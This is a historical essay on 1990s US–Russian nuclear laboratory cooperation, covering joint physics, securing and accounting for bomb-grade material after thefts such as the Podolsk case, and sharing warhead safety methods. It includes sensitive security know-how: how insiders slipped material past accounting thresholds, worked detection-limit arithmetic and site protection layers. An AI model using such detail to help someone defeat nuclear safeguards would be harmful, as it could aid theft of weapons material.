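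At Arzamas-16, Yuli Khariton, who had overseen the first Soviet atomic bomb, told the visiting Americans that his team had copied the American design because they knew it would work and their lives were at stake. At Chelyabinsk-70, the two delegations drafted a list of joint work covering basic science, control of nuclear material, and the safety of weapons. While drafting it, they found that the same word could mean different things in the two languages. The Americans signed the list with caveats that it meant nothing without their government's approval. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates the document to 29 February 1992 in *Early Lab-to-Lab in Five Documents*.

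Watkins approved the basic science almost at once. Everything else, even environmental work, had to go through the slower Nunn–Lugar process, in which several departments reviewed each project. The approvals continued at every step.

| Date | Step | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Shaner visits Chelyabinsk-70 | Permission from Washington, which he got with less than a week to spare |
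| October 1990 | Treaty negotiators visit Arzamas-16 | Two talks between Mikhailov and Gorbachev's deputy, and American consent |
| February 1992 | Directors exchange visits | Support from Watkins, the State Department and Mikhailov |
| March 1992 | Work on basic science begins | Watkins's approval, for science only |
| May 1992 | Laboratories agree ground rules with the Energy and State Departments | A promise to brief Washington on everything |
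| October 1992 | First contracts | Energy Department backing, but none of its programme money |
| June 1996 | Protocol widens the scientific work | An agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in 1995 and a directive from Clinton in March 1996 |

The events in the last row come from James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023).

### Why science came first

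Hecker gives several reasons for starting with physics. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*, he and other participants explain that Washington mainly wanted to prevent dangers such as theft, accidents and the loss of expertise, while scientists were drawn by the chance to discover something together. The Russians also wanted partners. Pavlovskii made clear that they did not want welfare, and his colleagues said that working with Los Alamos would raise their standing with their own cash-strapped government. Leaks would also do less harm. Hecker came home convinced that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did, so the United States had to guard its secrets but did not have to worry about giving away its science.

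These are good reasons, but the order was less deliberate than they suggest. The list of February 1992 already included nuclear material and weapons safety, and Hecker said in 1996 that controlling material had been his main interest from the beginning. Washington refused to let the laboratories work on it. According to Phippen, the main response to the list was "no way". The Russians would not discuss it either. On that first visit Hecker asked how they would check, within hours, whether all their plutonium was still there, and got "stony silence". Belugin did not admit to him until June 1994 that insider theft was a problem.

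Government negotiators started with security instead, and their talks about guarding nuclear material, which began in March 1992, had largely stalled by the end of 1993. Starting with security requires the weaker partner to begin by admitting a weakness, whereas physics let the Russians begin with something they were very good at. However, the order may not be the only reason the talks stalled. The government programme also had to spend its money on American goods, and Pilat thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as much to blame for the delays as the American one.

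Starting with science also delayed securing poorly guarded uranium and plutonium until more than two years after Hecker first raised the problem. If a thief had taken enough for a bomb from one of these institutes in 1993, that order would look like a serious mistake.

### The fear of leaks

Younger recalled that many people in the United States did not want the laboratories to work with the Russian institutes. They feared that the scientists would help with nuclear weapons or give away secrets, or that the money would end up with the Communist Party. The Russian government worried that the Americans would learn too much.

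The laboratories took a few practical precautions. When Pavlovskii gave Younger a list of proposed topics in Moscow in May 1992, Younger crossed out large sections because some topics were sensitive and others classified. He and Shaner decided to pay only for completed work, so that nobody could claim that Los Alamos had paid for something improper. When the Americans went to see the generator they were about to test at Arzamas-16, Russian technicians formed a ring around them and bumped into anyone who moved even twenty feet away from it.

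Hecker argued that the Russians already knew as much as the Americans. That was good reason to doubt that cooperation would teach them how to build bombs, but they could still have learned the particular weaknesses of American warheads, which is why the classified topics had to come off the list. His evidence was also limited to what his hosts chose to show him, although some of it was impressive. They had made detailed three-dimensional calculations of implosions, in which explosives squeeze the core of a bomb, on computers he thought were a thousand times worse than his own. Hugh Casey, who ran Los Alamos's industrial projects with the Russians, said that of all the foreign exchanges he had experienced, only this one brought more technical information into the United States than it sent out.

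### The first joint experiments

Younger, Fowler and two colleagues went to Arzamas-16 in June 1992. Belugin opened the meeting by saying that Americans talked and never did anything, told the visitors this would be their last visit unless something came of it, and walked out. By Friday the two sides had picked six topics and promised to do experiments on two of them within a year. They signed the contracts that autumn. Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 to test a ten-foot-tall generator at Arzamas-16, and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's magnetic field generators to use in New Mexico. The lab had spent nearly $300,000 a decade earlier copying one of his designs.

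The Energy Department did not want money meant for American weapons to go to Russia, so Hecker paid from a share of the laboratory's budget that directors could spend on research of their choice. He said they were on extremely thin ice.

Pavlovskii died in February 1993, and Younger feared that the work would end with him. At a banquet in Arzamas-16 soon afterwards, Younger sat next to Yuri Trutnev, a senior bomb designer, who suspected that the Americans would buy Russian technology and walk away. Other American buyers were boasting at the time about how little they had paid for it. The two men talked through the meal, and Younger says they left as friends, having agreed to proceed step by step.

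They tested the large generator in September 1993, with Russian explosives and American instruments. The following month eight Russians came to Los Alamos and became the first Russian scientists to do an experiment inside its security fence. They and the Americans measured how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can stand before it stops carrying electricity without resistance. By January 1994 the two laboratories had a contract that let them add new projects with as little as two pages of paperwork, up to a total of $2 million.

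The science was valuable in itself. *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, published by CISAC, the Stanford centre where Hecker later worked, reports that Russian scientists reached a record magnetic field of 28 million gauss in the mid-1990s. It also counts more than 400 joint publications and presentations from 1993 to 2013. The same relationships later let the laboratories start working together on warhead safety and the protection of nuclear material.

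### How far to trust the participants

Nearly all of this account comes from people who took part and were proud of it. Everyone at the round table worked at Los Alamos, and they were speaking in the laboratory's own journal at a time when their programmes needed money from Congress every year. Hecker ended the discussion by saying that he would like to hear the Russian version.

Hecker edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume book of more than 90 articles by or about more than 100 Russian and American participants. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016), an outside review, calls it by far the most comprehensive of a handful of first-hand sources. But the Russian articles had to pass a secrecy review before Hecker could print them, and after Russia annexed Crimea, his two Russian co-editors told him they could no longer publish a joint book. They planned a separate Russian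 edition with their own introductions.

The participants' memories also differ on details. At the round table, Hecker recalled a conversation in the test site's mess hall in which Simonenko suggested joint science experiments. In 2020 he placed what seems to be the same conversation at a steakhouse after the test. The round table dates the first contracts to October 1992, while Younger (1993), in *Russian-American Collaborations*, puts the signing in the week of 11 November. Hecker remembered that Mikhailov, at dinner in Moscow after the directors' visit, complained about the lack of money, but the Martin Center records only that he reacted positively to their list. These differences don't change the story much, and dated documents support the main sequence of events.

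The participants' explanation of why it worked should be treated with more caution. They credit personal trust, which they themselves supplied, and the officials who blocked or slowed them have left less testimony. Talmadge interviewed both government officials and laboratory staff for *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2005). She found that the work on nuclear material went best when officials set goals and found money while scientists built trust and ran the projects. Her finding gives outside support to part of the participants' view, but her account of the early years relies heavily on the same round table.

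### Paying scientists to do civilian research

The other approach was to pay weapons scientists for civilian work, whoever they worked with. In February 1992 Avrorin asked James Baker, the US Secretary of State, for money to keep his staff from leaving. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*, he predicted that all of them would stay if they had challenging projects, such as making industrial diamonds with explosives, and he did not want handouts or make-work jobs. Baker said that the United States and Germany were already discussing a centre to sponsor such work.

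This became the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union and Japan funded. It launched in May 1992 but did not pay out significant money until 1994. By 1996 it had about $84 million in funding, and Shaner estimated that the two Russian design laboratories had received between a quarter and a third of it, or $21 million to $28 million. For comparison, Los Alamos expected to send about $550,000 to Russia that year for joint physics.

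Belugin and Trutnev had at first called the centre nearly worthless. When Hecker pressed them to join, they said they would rather share information on sensitive subjects with the Americans than with a broad international group. Perhaps they trusted the Americans more because the Americans had the same kind of secrets to protect. Their staff took the centre's money once it arrived. A conference on environmental science at Chelyabinsk-70 in October 1992 produced twelve joint proposals, and the centre had funded seven or eight of them by 1996.

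Pete Domenici, a New Mexico senator, wanted projects that could eventually pay for themselves. After Younger told him about Belugin's complaint, he warned the Senate that the United States was driving the Russians "into the hands of the Chinese". He won $35 million for 1994 for a programme that paired American laboratories and companies with former Soviet institutes. Funding was supposed to rise to $50 million the next year, and private industry was supposed to take over after five years. Instead the programme got nothing for 1995 and expected $20 million for 1996, which made it hard to promise anyone a steady job.

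The Energy Department began the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 1998 to attract civilian employers to the closed cities themselves, starting with three. This was more ambitious and more difficult, because the fences and entry permits that protected the plutonium also kept out customers and investors.

Critics in Washington dismissed this kind of spending as foreign aid or industrial welfare. Pilat raised the more serious objection that many Americans did not think healthy Russian weapons laboratories were in their country's interest. Civilian grants help keep a weapons laboratory open and its designers together. Shaner replied that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons and material, it would be foolish to lose the people who knew how to look after them.

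It was also unclear how many scientists would have left without the grants. Hecker thought the danger had always been quite small, because the designers were patriots who had grown up in closed towns and were unlikely to move to Iraq, though he worried that they might one day sell their help over the internet. Pilat thought people had exaggerated the threat at first. If they were right, the small number who left is weak evidence that the grants kept the others there. Hecker also did not think that the programmes had converted weapons scientists to civilian careers, or that this was a realistic goal.

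Clinton's March 1996 directive aimed instead to sustain the scientific competence of the people responsible for both countries' nuclear stockpiles. By then the United States was paying Russian weapons scientists to take up other work while also helping them maintain their weapons expertise.

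## Helping Russia guard and count its nuclear material

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, a town south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. He is the first person known to have stolen bomb-grade material in Russia. He had worked at Luch for more than 25 years, inflation was reducing the value of his wages, and he wanted a new stove and refrigerator, according to the American broadcaster PBS. When his colleagues left to smoke, he filled a small vial and put it in his pocket. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony at home.

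Frontline, a documentary series on the same network, puts each theft at 50 to 70 grams, which would mean 21 to 30 trips over about five months. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who study nuclear smuggling, describe Smirnov taking smaller amounts almost daily. The plant did not detect the thefts. It had no radiation detectors at the doors, and Smirnov, whose work included weighing and recording uranium, knew which quantities were too small to show up in the books. Police arrested him that October at Podolsk railway station as he set off for Moscow to look for a buyer. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, they suspected him of stealing equipment and found the uranium only once he was in custody.

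### Counting when some always goes missing

A plant that processes uranium never ends the year with exactly the amount its books predict. Some material settles in pipes and ducts, and every measurement has an error. Accountants therefore compare what they should have with what they find, a method that CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a Washington research institute's account of the Smirnov case, describes:

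missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, so someone has to decide how large it can get before anyone investigates. Luch's procedures let staff write off a fixed percentage as "irretrievable loss". If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year and tolerates losses of 3 percent, 30 kilograms can disappear without an investigation, which is more than the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb. With the same allowance, a laboratory that handled only 50 kilograms a year could lose 1.5 kilograms, the amount Smirnov stole.

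A better method bases the limit on how precisely the plant can measure. Suppose the combined errors of its scales and instruments give the balance a standard error of 2 kilograms. When nothing has been stolen, the result will then be within 2 kilograms of zero about two times in three.

1. The accountants set an alarm level that an honest balance will exceed only 5 percent of the time. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, that level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 3.3 kilograms.
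2. A thief who takes exactly 3.3 kilograms has an even chance of escaping notice, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it.
3. For a 95 percent chance of raising the alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, which makes about 6.6 kilograms.

The plant can now expect to detect the loss of about a quarter of a bomb's worth of material, whereas before it could miss more than a whole bomb's worth. But it would still probably miss a theft like Smirnov's, because with these numbers a loss of 1.5 kilograms sets off the alarm only about one time in five. A small laboratory that measured well could do better because its errors would be smaller. Even then, a material balance reveals a theft only after the material has gone, so a detector at the door would have been a better defence against Smirnov than any bookkeeping.

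Many Russian plants were far from having this kind of problem. According to a Russian prosecutor's review, in an article that PBS reproduced, there were about ten criminal cases in four years, and thieves were getting around the "kilogram unit of measure". This seems to mean that the books left out amounts under a kilogram.

### The thefts that came to light

Between 1992 and 1994 police recovered weapons-usable material in at least seven clear cases that seemed to lead back to the former Soviet Union. Potter and Sokova (2002), who compared these cases with later ones, count Podolsk as the first. These are six of the best known:

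| Date | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium, enriched to 90 percent |
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | 0.1 kg of uranium, 50 percent, in a bank vault |
| July 1993 | Andreeva Guba naval base, Russia | 1.8 kg of uranium, 36 percent |
| 1994 | Moscow | 3 kg of uranium, 90 percent |
| August 1994 | Munich airport | 363 g of plutonium, on a flight from Moscow |
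| December 1994 | Prague | 2.7 kg of uranium, 88 percent |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* reports that the uranium in Vilnius came from the reactor institute at Obninsk and was hidden in four tonnes of beryllium, a light metal. Two naval servicemen committed the theft at Andreeva Guba. Atomic Archive gives the enrichment of the uranium in both cases.

The uranium in the table comes to about 9 kilograms, a little over a third of what a bomb needs. Augustson and Phillips (1996), in *Russian-American MPC&A* (material protection, control and accounting), wrote that no breach of Russian safeguards had led to the loss of enough material for a weapon. Ronald Augustson led this work at Los Alamos, and John Phillips led the American team at Obninsk. They may have been right, but nobody could have known, because many plants had never counted their material. The police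 caught Smirnov by luck, and the table would not include a thief who got away.

Russian officials played the cases down. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*, Georgy Kaurov of the ministry of atomic energy said that the seized material contained very little uranium-235 and that a bomb needed uranium enriched to at least 97 percent. Both claims were wrong, since the Podolsk uranium was 90 percent uranium-235 and bombs can use much less than that. The Munich case is more doubtful because German undercover agents had offered smugglers $260 million for four kilograms of plutonium. It is good evidence that someone could get hold of plutonium, but not that there were real buyers for it.

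### Securing a site, step by step

The Americans and Russians followed roughly the same steps at most sites, starting with a survey. When Augustson and his colleagues visited the Kurchatov Institute in June 1994, they found a building full of highly enriched uranium just off the streets of Moscow. The guard had no rifle, and some of the windows had no bars. Building 116, where they decided to work, had two small research reactors and about 80 kilograms of bomb-usable material, enough for three uranium bombs.

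Obninsk was a larger problem. Its staff were still counting its fuel disks in 1995. The disks contained eight tonnes of uranium and plutonium, and researchers stacked them to imitate the fuel of different reactors. A metal coating on each disk blocked most of its radiation, so a thief could safely carry off a few in his pockets. In November 1994, Phillips and specialists from five other American laboratories chose to start with the "Stone Sack", an isolated part of the building that contained two reactor rooms, a store and much of the material most attractive to thieves.

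The Energy Department later turned this approach into written guidelines. Teams were to put equipment close to the material, where a thief could not go around it, and give the most protection to whatever was easiest to turn into a bomb. They were to plan for a dishonest employee or a small gang, not for terrorists with explosives. As GAO explained in a 2001 audit, this let the department protect more material with the same money.

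Quick fixes followed the survey, including bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and locks, restricting entry to the rooms with nuclear material, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled it. At Building 116, workers cut down the bushes and trees that could hide an intruder, put up tall fences, and sealed every window and all but one of the entrances. None of this required the institute to know how much uranium it had, so the work could start at once. GAO later criticized the department for reporting buildings as "secure" when they had received only the quick fixes.

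The quickest obstacle to install at Mayak, which had produced much of the Soviet Union's plutonium, was a layer of interlocking one-ton concrete blocks. Workers laid them over trenches that contained more than 5,000 containers and over 15 tonnes of plutonium, enough for nearly 1,900 bombs. Thieves would need a long time to move the blocks, giving guards time to respond to an alarm.

Sensors and monitors came next. Obninsk got four layers of them:

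- at the outer fence, posts on either side of the road that measure the radiation from each departing vehicle;
- at the entrance to the reactor building, a detector sensitive enough to pick up a single disk;
- at the entrance to the Stone Sack, a booth called a people trap, which reads the worker's palm, badge and personal number, checks his weight, scans him for metal and radiation, and locks him in if anything is wrong;
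- in the reactor rooms and stores, cameras that look for small changes.

The metal detector matters because a thief can wrap uranium in lead to hide its radiation. Technocom, a Russian company founded by former weapons scientists from Arzamas-16, made the people trap.

The remaining steps deal with the material itself. The best description of them comes from an account of a model system that Arzamas-16 built in 1994 to imitate a warehouse for nuclear material. About half of its 39 linked devices were American and the rest were Russian. The Russians did all the design and construction, while the Americans contributed money, advice and equipment.

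In the model, every container has a bar code and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. A sealed container could still be a copy with something else inside, so staff also take its "radiation passport", a rough measurement of the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it. These form a pattern particular to that container, and a computer rejects the container if its pattern differs from the one on file.

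The passport can confirm that a can is the same one as before, but not how much material it holds. Finding the amount without opening the can takes two finer measurements. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so a detailed gamma-ray spectrum shows each isotope's share of the material. A neutron counter then measures the amount of an isotope whose atoms split by themselves, such as plutonium-240. If the counter finds 60 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 is 6 percent of the plutonium, the can holds 1 kilogram of plutonium.

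These measurements go into a computer inventory. When staff move a can, one of them enters its destination, another scans its bar code, and a timer starts. If nobody scans the can at the other end in time, an alarm sounds. The vault trays detect when someone lifts a can, and cameras watch the door. Only a team of two handlers and a security officer can get a key to the rooms. The three-person rule dates from Soviet times, but a computer now checks the identities of all three people.

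Converting a working institute took far longer than building the demonstration at Arzamas-16, which was running within about six months of the first contracts. At Obninsk, the team expected to need three years just to put bar codes on the disks.

The last steps were training and handover. Obninsk housed a training centre for the whole ministry, and over two decades some 10,000 specialists took courses from Russian and American teachers, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. Augustson and Phillips expected Russia to carry on alone from 2002. But the Russian economy got worse, the Americans kept finding more work, and by 2001 the Energy Department thought each site would need help for up to three years, or longer, after the equipment was installed. GAO's auditors saw one reason for continued help when they found the entrance gate to a building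 with nuclear material open and unguarded at a site that had received new equipment.

### Two routes to the same plants

The Defense Department had started this work two years before the laboratories. Talmadge reports that the department set aside about $10 million for it from the first $400 million Congress provided. The Defense, Energy and State Departments first had to agree on what American officials could say, so they managed about one serious exchange with Moscow every few months. They treated any change to an agreed position as a concession. The Russian ministry was reluctant to admit a weakness, and its officials had not settled who was responsible for what.

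The two governments signed an agreement on 2 September 1993, according to the National Academies' *Timeline of the U.S. Department of Energy-Ministry of Atomic Energy Cooperation*. The first project was a production line at Elektrostal, a fuel plant near Moscow, that made only low-enriched uranium, which is no use for a bomb. The plant also held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the Americans hoped to move on to next, but Moscow refused to give them access to any bomb-usable material until January 1995.

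The laboratories got their chance in April 1994, when Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, had an introductory meeting with Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy. Curtis had just faced complaints in Congress about reported thefts and the slow official programme. Hecker proposed adding work on securing nuclear material to Los Alamos's existing contract with Arzamas-16 for joint physics, and Curtis found $2 million for it. Younger, the physicist who had arranged the first joint experiments, telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, who got Moscow's approval within a weekend. In June the Americans signed six contracts at Arzamas-16 in two days.

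| | Government-to-government | Lab-to-lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Talks from March 1992 | Approval in April 1994 |
| First bomb-usable material protected | July 1995, at a fuel plant | December 1994, at Building 116 |
| Committed by September 1995 | $59 million | $17 million |
| Spent by September 1995 | About $4 million | $14 million |
| Countries | Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus | Russia only |
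| Goods and services | American as far as possible | American or Russian |
| Main sites by 1997 | Civilian institutes with little material, and Mayak | Warhead design laboratories, plutonium and enrichment plants, research institutes |

The funding figures and most of the dates come from GAO, and the information about sites comes from Talmadge. The laboratories protected their first building eight months after approval, while the governments took forty months from their first talks to reach the same point.

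The simplest reason Russian institutes preferred the laboratories is that the laboratories paid them. Weapons scientists were earning the equivalent of $30 to $50 a month. Los Alamos divided its money roughly equally between Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment, whereas the Defense Department wanted to spend all its money in the United States. Working with the laboratories also did not require anyone to admit a national failure. Russians had raised the problem earlier in private. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes a planning meeting in July 1993 at which a Russian asked his American counterpart what to do when you could no longer rely on people to obey the rules.

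The institutes also stood to gain within their own ministry. Il'kaev wanted Arzamas-16 to lead the work at all the ministry's sites, and the model system was a good advertisement. In May 1995 Mikhailov, the minister, had it moved to a conference room beside his office in Moscow, where more than a hundred officials and plant managers viewed it in one day. Russian scientists also brought the security service into the early discussions, so officers who might have vetoed a finished plan helped to shape it instead.

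This comparison is a little unfair to the governments. Their programme covered four countries, and in three of them work on bomb-usable material was only just beginning. The people who later worked so fast had also met through it. Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen got to know Il'kaev in Omaha in August 1992, at a government meeting about a warehouse for material from dismantled warheads. That October, at a government seminar in St Petersburg, Mullen drew a computerized accounting system on a paper napkin for Sergei Zykov, another Arzamas-16 scientist. Without those conversations, the later work would have taken much longer than eight months. Defense Department officials made a related complaint to GAO, which agreed to describe the two programmes as complementary.

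Talmadge's evidence on sites has a similar weakness. She shows that the laboratories reached more important sites than the government programme did, but that programme was meant mainly for civilian institutes, which usually have less material. The stronger evidence for her view is that Moscow refused the government negotiators access to bomb-usable material while the laboratories were installing fences and detectors around it.

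### How the two merged

The Clinton administration brought the two programmes together in stages. In the 1996 budget year it moved the government programme from the Defense Department to the Energy Department, on the understanding that it would work as the laboratories did, able to pay Russians under contract and buy Russian equipment. Laboratory experts went to Washington to help run both programmes, which left officials free to find money. The yearly budget rose from a little over $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997.

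High-level attention could still harm the cooperation. In 1995 the two governments decided to write a joint report for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin on the security of nuclear material. American officials insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plan to work at Russia's four warhead assembly plants before the Russian scientists had persuaded their own government to accept it. The Russian government promptly removed the plan, and the two sides never finished the report.

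In 1997, after several of the laboratories' supporters had left the administration, mid-level officials at the Energy Department merged the two programmes and took control. They did this because the law made the department responsible for the money, and because the laboratories had chosen buildings without an overall plan, had sometimes pushed their own products, and had sometimes picked tasks that would build trust over tasks that would do more to secure the material. One official told Talmadge that people in laboratories "are scientists, not policymakers". That is a fair point about a programme that cost over $100 million a year and relied on personal friendships.

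But the merger was clumsy. The department stopped calling meetings of the laboratories' steering group, wrote its 1998 guidelines without consulting the Russians, and applied them to projects already under way, freezing or cancelling some. A review team of laboratory specialists then checked every project against the guidelines, mostly from documents and without visiting the sites. By 2000 the team had reviewed 30 sites and found that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22. This gives some support to both sides, since most of the earlier work was sound but the reviewers could not confirm that it was at the other eight sites.

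Talmadge blames mainly this shift in control for the programme's slower progress and new disputes over access after 1997. Its effect is hard to separate from that of changes in Moscow, where Mikhailov resigned in 1998 and the security service was gaining power. She argues that the work with the Russian Navy is a useful test, because the laboratories kept running it separately and it continued to do well. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shift in control. The navy was a different partner, had its own reasons to want help after the theft at Andreeva Guba, and had chosen to take part after seeing the results at Building 116.

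### Guarding, removing or buying

Russia would agree to guarding the material on site because it could keep the uranium and plutonium it wanted for weapons, reactors and research. The disadvantage of this approach is that the work never ends. In 2001 the Energy Department expected to spend $2.2 billion on the programme by 2020, including $823 million to finish installing the security systems and about $712 million to help Russia run them afterwards.

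Removing nuclear material from a site ends the need to guard it there and to keep the locks working for years afterward. In November 1994, in an operation called Project Sapphire, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The uranium was leftover naval reactor fuel stored at a metal plant in the east of the country.

The conditions for this removal were unusual, however. Kazakhstan was giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil and had no use for the fuel, and the stock was small enough to fly out on a few aircraft. Moving nuclear material also exposes it to theft or accident, although a single well-guarded journey is probably safer than years in a poorly guarded store.

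Buying the material worked on a much larger scale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia sold the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its warheads, enough for 20,000 bombs, as fuel for power stations. Russia diluted the uranium first. Mixing 1 kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium with about 22 kilograms of natural uranium gives 23 kilograms at around 4.5 percent, which can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped raise the idea, according to Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*, an interview with an American physicist who worked on arms control. The interview also describes the deal as more market-driven than Nunn–Lugar. Russia had a commercial reason to keep delivering, and American power companies got fuel they needed anyway.

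The purchase took uranium from warheads, which Russia had guarded better than anything else, so it did little for the disks at Obninsk or the pellets in Building 116. Its main benefit was to keep that uranium out of the poorly guarded stocks as Russia dismantled weapons. The purchase was slow, with the last shipment leaving in 2013, and it could not have worked for plutonium. Mixing bomb uranium with uranium-238 makes it harmless because a thief would need an enrichment plant to separate the two. Plutonium has no comparable isotope to dilute it, and a chemist can extract it from any other element.

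Small stocks cost the most to guard per bomb's worth of material. GAO estimated in 1996 that securing a facility would cost $5 million to $10 million. At the lower figure, protecting the 80 kilograms in Building 116 would cost over $1.5 million per bomb's worth. At Mayak, even $10 million would come to little more than $5,000 for each bomb's worth of plutonium under the blocks. Moving the material from many small buildings into a few large ones would therefore make sense, and the Energy Department planned to spend $387 million on this and on diluting some of the uranium. But an institute that gave up its uranium would also give up the experiments it did with it, and perhaps the status that came with having it. By February 2001 the Russian ministry had still not said which buildings it would close.

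## Sharing warhead safety methods without revealing weapon designs

The fences, detectors and concrete blocks that the Americans paid for in Russia were all outside the weapons, and an engineer can fit a detector to a doorway without knowing what a warhead looks like inside. Helping a rival make the warhead itself safer is harder, because the method is part of the weapon and engineers cannot discuss it usefully for long without getting into facts that both governments keep secret.

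Methods for making a warhead one-point safe can be hard to share without revealing its design. A warhead contains high explosive that squeezes a core of nuclear material. If the warhead is one-point safe, an accident that sets off the explosive at any single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. That definition is public, but an adviser who wanted to help a rival meet it would probably have to discuss the shape of the core and the layout of the explosive, which are part of the design. Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use, raise a similar difficulty. The idea of putting a lock on a bomb is safe to share, but the details of how the lock connects to the firing circuits could help an enemy get around it.

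### Ding's theory

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why the United States shared such methods with some rivals and withheld them from others.

1. A simple safety technology can pass between rivals as an idea. The recipient learns what it does and builds its own version.
2. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that passes between people working together and that documents do not capture.
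3. People who work together closely enough to pass on tacit knowledge also expose sensitive information about their weapons.
4. Rivals accept that risk only if they trust each other, and they build this trust through earlier technical exchange.

A political explanation would instead be based on how much the donor fears an accident, how hostile the two governments are, or what the law allows. Ding claims that a government can have every reason to help and still fail to, because its experts and the other side's have not worked together before.

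He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases.

| Recipient | Technology | Earlier technical exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple permissive action links | Very little | Shared as a concept |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex permissive action links | Some, mostly narrow | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex permissive action links | Very little | Withheld |
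| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security | Extensive | Shared |

In the Soviet case, President Kennedy's administration told Moscow about the locks without handing over the technology, even though these were the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this case as a precedent for helping to make a competitor's AI safer. It is unclear how much the disclosure helped, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to control their officers and might have invented such locks without an American hint.

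American locks later became much more complicated, and some could disable the weapon after repeated wrong codes. Engineers built these locks into the warhead's internal circuits, so sharing one would have revealed parts of the warhead's design.

### The fear of hidden switches

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. But the United States withheld its complex weapon locks from Pakistan, partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Although a lock does not make a bomb, an official could reasonably argue that it helps a country keep one ready for use.

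Pakistan had its own reason to hesitate. A permissive action link can stop a bomb from working, so a government that accepts one from a foreign power has to trust that the supplier has not kept a code or built in a switch that would disable the weapons in a crisis. Inspecting the device doesn't settle the matter, because a hidden function is hard to find in complex electronics. The supplier could ease the fear by explaining exactly how the device works, but that would reveal too much about its own weapons if they use similar locks.

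Sharing a simple idea avoids this problem, because the country receiving it can build its own lock and know what is inside. The Americans and Russians later did something similar with more complex technology.

### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

In 1992 the US government refused to let its laboratories work with the Russians on weapons safety. In the spring of 1993 the laboratories proposed a series of workshops on "surety", their term for the safety, security and control of weapons. According to Potter and Sokova, both sides understood the workshops as an interim measure while their governments worked out a framework for more sensitive exchanges. The two sides had held four workshops by April 1994. A Californian newspaper's report on the fourth was headlined "We'd love them to apply the talk to the weapons", which suggests that the discussions had stayed general.

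On 16 December 1994 Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy, and Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in Moscow. Its full title, listed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, refers to the "exchange of technical information". The two governments agreed to talk and study together, not to supply each other with warhead parts.

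A joint steering committee oversaw the work. Below it, a coordinating group could set up working groups on the agreed topics and write the procedures for exchanging information, which the steering committee had to confirm. Both bodies decided by consensus, so either country could block any step. The American participants were the Energy and Defense Departments and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The Russian participants included the ministries of atomic energy and defense and the weapons institutes.

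This arrangement was slower than the contracts for joint physics, but it gave the officials responsible for secrets a say before a project began, and scientists with approval from both governments could speak more freely within its limits.

Warhead safety may also have been less sensitive than outsiders assumed. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker 2023), which collects the memories of people who started the work, includes a Russian view that the topic was important but not too sensitive to discuss. Both countries wanted to prevent an accident, and neither gained a military advantage from the other having one. Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk) completed several safety projects with the American laboratories, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* shows photographs and diagrams from them.

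### Saying no without saying why

The scientists still needed a way to help each other without giving away classified answers. One method was negative guidance, which means telling a partner only whether they are on the right track. A Russian engineer might describe how he planned to solve a problem, and an American who knew a better solution could tell him only that his plan would not work.

An adviser who answers only yes or no reveals less than a full explanation would, but still reveals something. Suppose there are 16 plausible ways to build a device and only one works. If the adviser answers any yes-or-no question, the partner can ask whether the answer is among the first eight, keep halving the remaining group, and find it in four questions. If the adviser comments only on one complete proposal at a time, each "no" removes a single option, and the partner may need 15 answers. So the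 method protects a secret only if the adviser controls which questions to answer and keeps track of how many he has answered.

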